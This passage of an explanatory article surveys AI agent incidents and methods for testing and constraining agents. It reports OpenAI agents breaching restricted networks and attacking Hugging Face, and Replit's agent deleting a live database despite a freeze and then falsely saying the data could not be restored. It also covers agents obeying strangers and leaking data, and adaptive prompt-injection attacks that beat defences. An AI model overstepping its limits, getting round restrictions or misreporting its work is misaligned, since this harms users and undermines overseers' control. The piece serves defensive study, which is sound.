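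Filters can also block people who have a good reason to handle dangerous material. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards rejected the logs because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw messages on the board and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI's security team connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion ended. The company estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It improved that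 monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would work in a different one.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at the company and published their own analysis. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May and June fall outside that period.

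OpenAI combined patching with broader controls. It removed Artifactory from the research environment, tightened network isolation, and required monitoring of written reasoning in tests with its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

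### One database and eleven warnings

A year earlier, in July 2025, an agent deleted a live database on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. The database belonged to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for founders of software companies, and held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters in its published account. The agent deleted the data anyway after some queries returned nothing. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

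This was a design mistake with a discrete fix, not a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules, because there was no attacker. The app used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised, and the agent had full access to it. Only an instruction in the context protected the data, as with the emails that Yue's agent deleted.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The company began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and The Stack quotes Masad as saying this would prevent such deletions "categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, an agent's sessions connect to the development database. As long as the agent has no other route to the live data, it cannot delete that data, regardless of what it has read or how it interprets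 a freeze.

The separation doesn't make the agent obey a freeze. Replit also added a planning-only mode, where users can discuss changes without risking their code, but SaaStr doubted that this would truly enforce a freeze. The false statement about recovery was harder to fix in code. Replit gave the agent access to its internal documentation, including the pages on backups, which makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

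### Agents that took orders from strangers

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), failures usually began with a request from someone who had no right to make it. The researchers set up six OpenClaw agents with memory, email accounts, chat and unrestricted command-line access. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

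A researcher asked an agent she didn't own to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After she pressed it and approved a drastic alternative, it wiped its entire local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the software.

Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but sent it when he asked for the whole email that contained it. The agent that wiped its email setup had also given a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine of them.

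The agents had much more authority than their tasks required. Shapira and colleagues deliberately went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that its agents are not meant for several users. They wanted to establish that such failures can happen, so their eleven case studies don't show how common the failures are.

A rule that only the owner may give orders would have prevented the disclosures, and code can enforce it by checking who sent each message. But the rule wouldn't suit an agent that has to answer emails from other people, because it must do some of what strangers ask. For example, it would have to send a supplier the delivery address but withhold the bank details in the same mailbox.

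The researchers fixed some problems by rewriting instructions. One agent kept replying to emails it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. They first asked it to invent a way of keeping track, then limited it to unread emails. Shapira and colleagues compare this to debugging ordinary software, with prompts in place of code. Unlike a code fix, however, an instruction may work in the cases the researchers try and fail in others.

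It was easy to shut an agent down but hard to know when to do it. An owner whose two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. When the researchers later set up such an exchange on purpose, the agents ended it after about an hour.

### Does "rogue" describe these agents?

The security writer Schneier (2026) used the word "rogue" for AISI's case in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, and Fortune used it for OpenAI's. The journalist Higgins (2026) objects in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* that the word implies an independent decision to do something forbidden. He was responding to September reports that OpenAI's agents, when they struggled to collect information, had accessed Australian and US government databases. He sees no sign that OpenAI had restricted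 the agents from hacking. He argues that agents without proper restrictions will use whatever means are available, and that calling them rogue shifts responsibility from the company to its software.

Whether his objection applies depends on what stood in the agent's way.

| Case | Instructions against the action | Technical barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | No specific ban on using the open internet or deceiving people | None between the agents and the internet |
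| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The task set a different target, as one agent noted in its reasoning | Restricted network access, which the agents bypassed by exploiting flaws |
| Replit | Eleven warnings during a code freeze | None between the agent and the live data |
| *Agents of Chaos* | The agents had designated owners, but complied with most requests from others | Few, since the agents had an unrestricted command line |

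Higgins is most convincing about AISI, which had granted the access and hadn't forbidden its use. His objection also fits *Agents of Chaos*, where the agents rarely acted without a person prompting them, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. OpenAI had restricted network access, the agents broke through the restriction, and some of them wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. We can say they exceeded known limits without supposing they had purposes of their own, since they were still looking for answers to a test.

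He is less convincing when he says OpenAI could easily have solved the problem by telling its agents not to access private servers. AISI gave no such instruction, so we can't tell from its incident whether one would have worked. Replit's agent ignored eleven warnings. OpenAI's results with its production harness and system prompt suggest that instructions can help a great deal, but an agent can still override them.

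He is right that responsibility stays with the operators. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff chose the reduced safeguards, issued the shared credential and let the June run continue. A company may also benefit if the public thinks its models are powerful enough to escape. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That suspicion does not fit the Hugging Face case well, because the victim detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI came forward.

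If the failure lies in permissions, the case for controllability is stronger in one respect, because the term covers what the people in charge can limit and stop as well as what the model does. Permissions also have to change as models do. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. The same setting became too permissive when a more capable model used it.

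Higgins's argument weakens the case in another respect, because many of the remedies, such as separate databases, restricted networks and narrow credentials, were ordinary security practice long before language models. Every agent in these four cases had more authority than it needed, so the incidents are poor evidence about agents with the right permissions. A refund agent that is allowed only to pay £54 for a cracked kettle may still pay it to a customer whose kettle arrived intact. Such a mistake would seldom lead to an incident report, and tighter permissions wouldn't prevent it.

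## How can an agent be tested when its path changes?

Because permissions can't prevent every wrong refund, the retailer needs tests that show how often its agent makes one. Testing a conventional refund program is fairly simple. A tester enters a £54 order delivered nine days ago and expects a refund of £54. If the program does something else, she can reliably reproduce the failure. After a programmer fixes the bug, the tester keeps the test, which will fail if the bug returns. A coverage tool lists the branches of the program her tests have run.

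An agent disrupts each of these steps. Its wording and order of lookups vary, so testers can't specify a single expected output, and a failure may not recur. Processing one ticket can also run almost every line of the harness, so branch coverage can be nearly full after only one context has been tested. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that engineers have no accepted substitute for coverage. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes counting the tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and models that the tests have exercised. Such counts can reveal an untested tool, but they don't show which phrases in a ticket affect the decision.

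A passing regression test is also much weaker evidence of a fix when the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose the agent pays wrongly in 10% of runs on a certain ticket, a developer adds a sentence to its instructions, and the next run is correct. That run had a 90% chance of being correct even if the new sentence did nothing. The developer would need 29 correct runs in a row before the chance of getting them all without a real fix fell below 5%.

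### Tool calls and final state

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a refund-agent test that doesn't depend on exact wording. Code checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It also searches the record of tool calls for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message. A language model grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

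Anthropic advises testers to grade what the agent produced and not to require an exact sequence of calls, because agents often find valid routes that testers didn't foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy, although its solution was better for the customer. (A retailer might be less pleased with an agent that finds loopholes in its refund policy.)

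However, checking only the final state can miss mistakes made along the way. If the agent refunds £54 to the right card without verifying the customer, the database looks the same as after a proper run. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) therefore checks recorded runs for forbidden tools, unsupported answers and steps in the wrong order. On 55 synthetic cases with 30 planted faults, each kind of check found ten faults, and together they found all 30. Gupta designed the cases to produce this split, so it doesn't show how often real agents fail in each way. For the refund agent, a sensible compromise is to require the few orderings that matter, such as verifying the customer before issuing the refund, and allow the other steps in any order.

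The expected final state can also be wrong or too narrow. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, τ-bench passes a run only if the database matches one expected result exactly and the agent's replies contain certain text. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in these tasks. These people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs that τ-bench passed. Customers' judgments aren't a reliable test either, since someone who gets a refund against the shop's policy will probably be satisfied.

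### Properties that must hold on every path

In property-based testing, the tester writes rules that every run must obey and has a program generate the cases. The generator can vary the price, the delivery date, the type of item and the customer's wording. For the refund agent, such a test could look like this:

```
for each generated ticket:
    start a fresh copy of the shop and run the agent
    check that refunds on the order never exceed its total
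    check that every refund went to the card that paid
    check that the identity check came before any refund
    check that no refund went to a clearance item
```

The test will catch a £540 refund for a £54 kettle whatever route the agent takes, even one that nobody foresaw, but it will miss mistakes that no rule describes, such as a needless handover to a person. An agent that never pays anyone also passes all four checks, so the retailer must test separately how often eligible customers get their money.

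Google recommends tracking pass rates over batches of runs, since blocking a release on one noisy result can hold up harmless changes. This makes sense for the share of tickets that the agent resolves, but less so for these four rules, because one confirmed violation of a rule shows that the agent can break it.

### Changes that shouldn't alter the decision

Sometimes the tester doesn't know the right answer, perhaps because the refund policy is ambiguous. A metamorphic test avoids this problem by comparing two runs whose results should have a known relation. The simplest relation is that a paraphrased request should get the same decision. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports 191 such relations for language tasks, drawn from a review of 1,024 papers. The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models.

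A metamorphic test for the refund agent needs repeated runs. If the agent refunds a ticket with probability 0.9, two runs of the identical ticket will lead to different decisions 18% of the time. The test should therefore compare rates:

```
copy a ticket and add one polite sentence to the copy
run each version 200 times, each in a fresh copy of the shop
fail if the refund rates differ by more than 10 percentage points
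```

With 200 runs of each version, chance alone produces a gap that large at most about one time in twenty. The test can show that politeness affects refunds even if nobody knows whether the customer deserves one. But an agent that refunds everybody passes, and a careless paraphrase can change the request, as in the Princeton study's question about the census. A failed test also doesn't give the developer a line of code to fix.

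### Broken tools

In fault injection, the tester makes a component fail on purpose. For the refund agent, a revealing test is to let a payment go through but lose its confirmation. The agent receives a timeout, and if it tries again, the customer may get £108 for a £54 kettle. The property test's rule about the order total would catch this.

However, automatic retries can keep a fault from reaching the agent, as the Princeton study's pseudocode suggests. A harness that retries a payment could also pay twice before the model produces another token. Fault injection also covers only the faults that someone thought to simulate. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects concern security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and note that current frameworks rarely let testers inject faults.

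### Simulated customers

Testers usually have a language model play the customer so that they can run thousands of conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with real people on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its success rate was 77.8% with the most favourable one.

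Simulated customers were more cooperative than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to supply every detail at once. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks, which removes the step the task should test. The people in the comparison were paid to play a role and had none of their own money at stake, so angry customers with real problems may be even harder for an agent to handle.

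A prompt based on these findings brought some of a simulator's habits closer to people's but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

### Replaying a recorded failure

Suppose the agent once confused two numbers and refunded £4,417 on order 4417. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) turn such incidents into regression tests. Their software records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can later replay the run without querying the model.

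If every step returns its recorded output, the test is useless for checking a repaired refund tool. The tool never runs, so the test reports the £4,417 refund whether or not the developer has fixed anything. Chronicle therefore lets her run chosen steps with new code and take the rest from the recording:

```
load the recording of the £4,417 refund
return the model's recorded tool call
run the new refund function live, on a test database
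check that the function refuses and no money moves
```

Chawla and Koul tested this on six incidents, including one in which an agent refunded an amount equal to the order number. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests detected 51 of them, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through again. Replaying every step detected none. But 110 of the changes had no effect on the tool's decision for the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have found them. For example, the refund test covers only order 4417, so it wouldn't reveal that a flat limit of £200 still lets the agent pay £150 on order 150.

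All six incidents used a simulated model, so they provide no evidence about how the model itself would behave. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out when a replay is faithful. The task, code and settings must stay fixed, the ordinary code must be deterministic, and the recording must include every outside result that affects the run. The software must also check that each new request matches the recorded one before returning the recorded answer.

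That last check fails if the developer edits the agent's instructions, because the model would now receive a different context and might produce a different call. Replay therefore suits fixes in code. A new prompt or model needs fresh runs, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often a repeated model call produces the same action. The choice of comparison also matters. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), two replay methods looked very different under a strict text comparison but similar when judged by the final database and the task's checker.

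### How many runs are enough?

The chance of seeing a behaviour of probability *p* at least once in *n* independent runs has the same form as pass@k:

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs at AISI. At that rate, a tester who does five runs has about a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

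A tester who sees no failures wants to know what rate she can rule out. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Runs | Chance of missing a 21% behaviour | Chance of missing a 1% behaviour | Upper bound if all runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 95% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 37% | 3.0% |
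| 300 | almost 0 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.1% |

To support a claim that improper refunds occur in fewer than 0.1% of runs, the retailer needs about 3,000 runs without an improper refund. If one of those runs includes one, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 0.16%, and she needs roughly 4,700 runs in total, with no further improper refunds, to bring it back to 0.1%.

A bound on the failure rate applies only to contexts like those in the sample. Suppose a tester runs a shop's agent on 100 tickets, 30 times each, and sees no failure. If the agent always does the same thing on a given ticket, the repeats add no information. The result then supports a failure rate below 3% across tickets, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would support. Drawing 3,000 different tickets at random from the shop's real tickets would be better. Even this sample would provide little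 evidence about the weeks after Christmas if customers then return different goods for different reasons.

The runs must also start from a clean environment, as with pass^k. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

Finally, the bound applies only to one version of the model, prompt and tools. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updated the model without announcing it.

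### Stopping early

Repeating such tests after every change is expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. At $5 to $15 a run, 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. About 100 runs are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% when the old rate is already known. If the retailer has to estimate the old rate as well, it needs over 200 runs of each version.

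Testers can save money by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear and allowing a third verdict, "inconclusive", when it isn't. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this kind of sequential test used 78% fewer runs. Each run cost only about three cents, so the experiments don't show how much the method would save on long, expensive tasks. Bhardwaj also compares summaries of the agents' paths, which revealed 86% of changes in a setting where pass/fail results revealed none. A changed path isn't necessarily worse, so someone still has to look at the difference.

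Stopping early requires a special test. If a tester recalculates an ordinary significance test after every run, she will eventually reject a perfectly good agent by chance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose the retailer claims that its agent handles at least 90% of every large group of tickets correctly, and an auditor suspects that the rate for damaged goods is only 60%. She starts with £1 and multiplies it after each ticket by

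P(result if the rate is 60%) / P(result if the rate is 90%)

A correct decision multiplies her money by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and a mistake multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or four. If the true rate is 90%, she gains nothing on average, because 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.1 × 4 = 1. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most one in twenty, whenever she decides to stop. Three mistakes in five tickets would give her 4³ × (⅔)², or about £28, which is enough to reject the retailer's claim.

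She may use earlier results to choose which group to examine next, as long as she then draws tickets from it at random. In one set of simulations, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues needed only 15 to 25 cases when they had good prior knowledge of the weak spot. In another experiment, they audited a system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category, and their automatic auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. *CELEUS* (2026) also chooses the most informative cases and lets the tester stop at any time, but it estimates average performance.

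Passing such an audit means little if the auditor is weak. In the simulations, audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. A sequential test can expose a bad agent quickly, but it can't show that failures are rare much faster than the ordinary calculation can. The best possible bet against a failure rate of 0.1% multiplies the tester's money by 1/0.999 after each clean run, so she needs 2,995 clean runs to turn £1 into £20.

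### Who checks the grader?

Reading 3,000 transcripts by hand is impractical, so a program or a model usually grades them. Grading programs can also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

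A model used as a judge can be consistent but wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with τ²-bench's scoring only 56.2% of the time. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with two human annotators on four policies. The judge reported violations in 77% of cases and the humans in 20%. The judge found 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its reports were correct.

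*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that some judges miss most failures by agents that handle real transactions, and argues that testers should use the measured miss rate to correct their results. If a judge catches one failure in five, 3,000 runs without a reported failure support a failure rate below 0.5%. The bound would be 0.1% if the judge caught every failure.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it reads. In *trajectory-judge*, a model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs with certain faults. Because these faults hadn't changed the reply, it flagged the corresponding faultless runs just as often. When it had to check each step, the same model found every fault of these kinds and flagged none of 100 faultless runs. The runs came from a simple simulated support desk. In the coding tasks of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with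 people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but had trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions across a long log.

For the refund agent, code should check the amounts, cards and order of steps, and a judge should grade only what code can't check. The retailer can estimate the judge's error rates by having people grade a sample of the same runs, including runs that the judge passed.

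### Lessons from a joint government exercise

In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents together to learn how such tests go wrong. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

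The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

The simulated tools caused other problems. A fake GitHub search didn't accept common search syntax, so agents failed when they searched in the normal way. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that can't operate its tools may look safe if testers count only harmful actions. A few agents also noted that they were in a simulation, and some carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life. The test may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave in real use.

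Another part of the exercise gave two agents ten attempts at each of 79 cybersecurity tasks. One agent had mixed results on 57% of the tasks and the other on 49%. Uncertainty about average success fell over the first five attempts and hardly changed after that. Five attempts per task may be enough to compare two agents' averages, but they are far too few to test for a rare, harmful action.

### When someone searches for the worst ticket

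All the bounds above concern failures that turn up by chance. Recall the phrase that appears in one ticket in 2,000 and always produces an improper refund. A random sample of 3,000 tickets has a 22% chance of missing it. If only an attacker would ever write the phrase, random sampling won't find it at all. For a ticket *x*, the two relevant rates are

average-case failure rate = average over x of P(failure | x)

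worst-case failure rate = maximum over x of P(failure | x)

Ordinary customers produce something close to the average, while an attacker looks for the maximum.

Researchers have often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make models produce harmful content. It used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the defence's response to each attempt to choose the next. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against two defences that emphasise trusted instructions, attacks from a fixed list had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. In a competition with more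 than 500 participants, people beat the defences in every scenario tested.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They tested defences from 2025 or earlier, and warn that their figures aren't comparable across defences. A current refund agent might well resist more attacks, but a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that it does, because developers can tune a defence to the list.

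A tester can report how many people attacked the agent, what they knew about it and how many attempts they had. She can't conclude from 3,000 failed attacks that future attacks will succeed less than 0.1% of the time, because the next attacker may use a method that nobody tried. The possible loss is easier to bound, because a cap in the refund function applies however the attacker words the ticket.

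## Which limits can be enforced outside the model?

Code in the refund function can enforce a cap on refunds, but an agent can exceed a cap that is written only in its instructions. In announcing its Agent Control Specification, Microsoft calls system prompts useful but not enforceable, because the model receives them in the same stream as text that an attacker may control.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the model didn't follow an instruction from the user. Sometimes compaction had removed the instruction from the context, but in 38 reports the model simply ignored it.

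In May 2026 Li and colleagues measured how much written safeguards help an agent obey. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 high-risk tasks, each with a restriction or control signal the agent should obey. An OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.2 failed 63% of the tasks. Adding safety instructions as skills (packaged guidance that an agent loads) reduced this only to 58% with one set-up and 59% with another. However, an agent could also fail by giving usable advice towards a forbidden goal, so the score partly measures willingness to help with harmful requests. Li and colleagues did not test enforcement outside the model.

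### Narrow credentials and tools

Developers can limit an agent's access before its first tool call. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. When the kettle ticket arrives, the harness can identify the logged-in customer, obtain an access token that covers only her orders, and offer the model the four support tools. The tools' code holds the token, so the model never reads it. If the model requests another customer's order, the database rejects the query.

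This guarantees that no text can make the agent use access it doesn't have, provided there is no other route to the same data. A command line often provides one, though a refund agent doesn't need a command line. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the command line could be used to bypass restrictions on an agent's built-in tools. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could print it with the `cat` command. Blocking the `rm` command doesn't prevent deletion either, because a line of Python can also delete files.

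The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), a community that publishes security guidance, ranks "excessive agency" third in its latest list of risks for applications built on language models. The term covers agents with more tools, permissions or independence than they need. The project compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity reports that the ranking and the incident data agreed most clearly on this risk.

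Credentials can't limit an agent to the good uses of a permission. Microsoft's example is a token for posting to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary may be fine, but the same action becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Similarly, the permission that lets the retailer's agent pay a deserved refund also lets it pay an undeserved one.

### A policy check before each call

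A policy check can take the details of a call into account. The model proposes a call, and the harness passes the tool's name and arguments to a separate program before running anything. The program compares them with written rules and either lets the call run, blocks it or sends it to a person. If it blocks the call, the harness adds the reason to the context so that the agent can try something else. For the refund agent, a rule could look like this:

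```
before issue_refund(order, amount, card):
    block unless all of these hold:
        this run verified the identity of the order's customer
        the shop delivered the order at most 30 days ago
        the item is not a clearance item
        amount + earlier refunds on the order <= order total
        card == the card that paid for the order
    if amount > 200, wait for a supervisor to approve this call
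    otherwise run the call
```

The program has to look up the order total, delivery date and card in the shop's database. If it took them from the model's arguments, the model could pass the check by entering £540 for both the refund and the total. With correct data, the rule produces the same result for the same call however the customer words her ticket.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event, the conditions to check and the response. The first example requires the user's confirmation before the agent transfers money to someone who isn't a family member. A rule can also stop the run, perform a preset action or have the model re-examine its plan, although re-examination again depends on the model.

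The language was tested on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none in any of ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid on anything outside a list of objects that may get wet. This protects a laptop, but it would also stop the robot from filling a harmless container that nobody had added to the list.

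False alarms were more common with coding agents. Of the 333 programs the rules stopped, the researchers found 58 harmless and let them run. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle risks that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robot instead, those rules caught 71% of the hazards.

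### Rules that change with the task

A fixed rule can limit a refund to the order total, but other permissions depend on what the agent learns during a run. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task and uses ordinary code to enforce it. The code blocks a call if any rule forbids it or no rule allows it.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes after each tool result. Because an attacker could influence these proposals, a program called an SMT solver checks them. It can determine whether any tool call satisfies one set of logical conditions and violates another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

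A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Suppose the current policy allows refunds of up to £200 on order 4417. The order record gives a price of £54, and the model proposes lowering the cap to that amount. Every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one, so the change takes effect. Then the agent reads a claim in a delivery note that a supervisor has approved £500, and the model proposes raising the cap to £500. The solver finds that the new policy would allow a refund of £500 and the old one would not, so the change needs approval.

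This guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but they may be too broad from the start. Progent assumes that the person making the request is honest. A retailer can't assume that about its customers, so it should write the limits on refunds itself. Progent supports such fixed policies and gives them priority over the model's. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people also make mistakes when writing policies by hand.

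Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these tests, Shi, He and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from the policies that the model wrote and not from the solver's warnings. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions.

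The agents in Progent's main tests ran on GPT-4o. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left AgentDojo out of its tests because newer models resisted the benchmark's attacks without any defence. Progent would therefore probably help a current agent less on AgentDojo, though it could still help against stronger attacks.

Progent's rules cover the arguments of a single call, so they can't directly require an earlier identity check. FORGE, from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can also apply rules to earlier events. *Agenra* (2026), which describes another system for authorising agents' actions, notes that FORGE's guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor and the monitor observes events correctly.

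### A standard place for the check

A retailer with agents in three frameworks would have to build its policy check three times. The Agent Control Standard may remedy this. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation. According to the project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines hooks in agent platforms and how to enforce portable safety policies through them.

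At a hook, the agent's platform submits the next step to a separate program called a Guardian. Mandl and colleagues list five possible answers: allow, deny, modify, escalate or defer. If the model requests £540 for the kettle, the Guardian could change the amount to £54 or refer the call to a supervisor.

An early roadmap for the *Agent Control Standard* leaves some features for its third version, including the ability to deny or modify actions through MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. Microsoft's similarly named specification defines eight points for checks, including one before and one after each tool call. Each check can use only the information the harness supplies. If a rule requires an identity check before a refund, and the harness leaves out the record of that check from earlier in the run, the rule will block a legitimate refund.

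A shared interface makes rules easier to reuse and inspect, but someone still has to decide what the rules should allow. For example, a badly chosen refund limit would cause the same problem in all three frameworks.

### Labels that follow the data

A policy check can approve a call even though the agent got the idea from a stranger. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and limiting what an agent may do after reading it. In APPA, a label contains a set of permitted readers *R* and a level of trust *t*. When the agent reads something new, the software combines the two labels:

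(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

The combined label takes the lower of the two trust levels and allows only the readers that both labels allow. Suppose the refund agent's context is trusted, and both the customer and the staff may read it. The agent then opens a seller's note that only staff may read and that the retailer doesn't trust. From then on, the whole context is untrusted and only staff may receive information from it. The rule is cautious because nobody can reliably determine which sentence in the context influenced the model's next output.

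APPA checks labels twice. Before a tool call, it works out the label that the context would have after the call, and checks that. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. Checking only the context's current label would allow the email, because the context contains nothing confidential yet. APPA therefore includes the ledger's restrictions in the first check. When the tool returns its result, APPA checks the actual data before the model can read it, since the result may differ from what the tool's developers declared.

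Labels can block a lot of legitimate work. Customers write all support tickets, so if the refund tool accepted only trusted contexts, the agent could never pay a refund. APPA can let the work continue by requiring a missing step, such as an approval, or by passing the data through a program that the retailer trusts to clean it. It can also start a temporary copy of the agent to read the untrusted text and return only answers in a fixed form.

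For the seller's note, the form might ask for a parcel weight and a yes or no to whether the seller reported damage. The copy can't return the sentence about a supervisor approving £500 because the form has no place for it. It can still give a false "yes". The retailer has to decide whether to trust the answer, and a correct format is no evidence that it is true. (CaMeL takes the separation further by keeping untrusted data out of the planning step altogether.)

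Kravchenko and colleagues ran 1,320 tests of agents under APPA's protection, using three recent models, and no attack succeeded. The agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. In comparison runs without enforcement, attacks succeeded 30% to 69% of the time. If the protected runs were independent, they would support an attack success rate below about 0.2%. However, they repeated only 44 task designs, so this bound is too optimistic.

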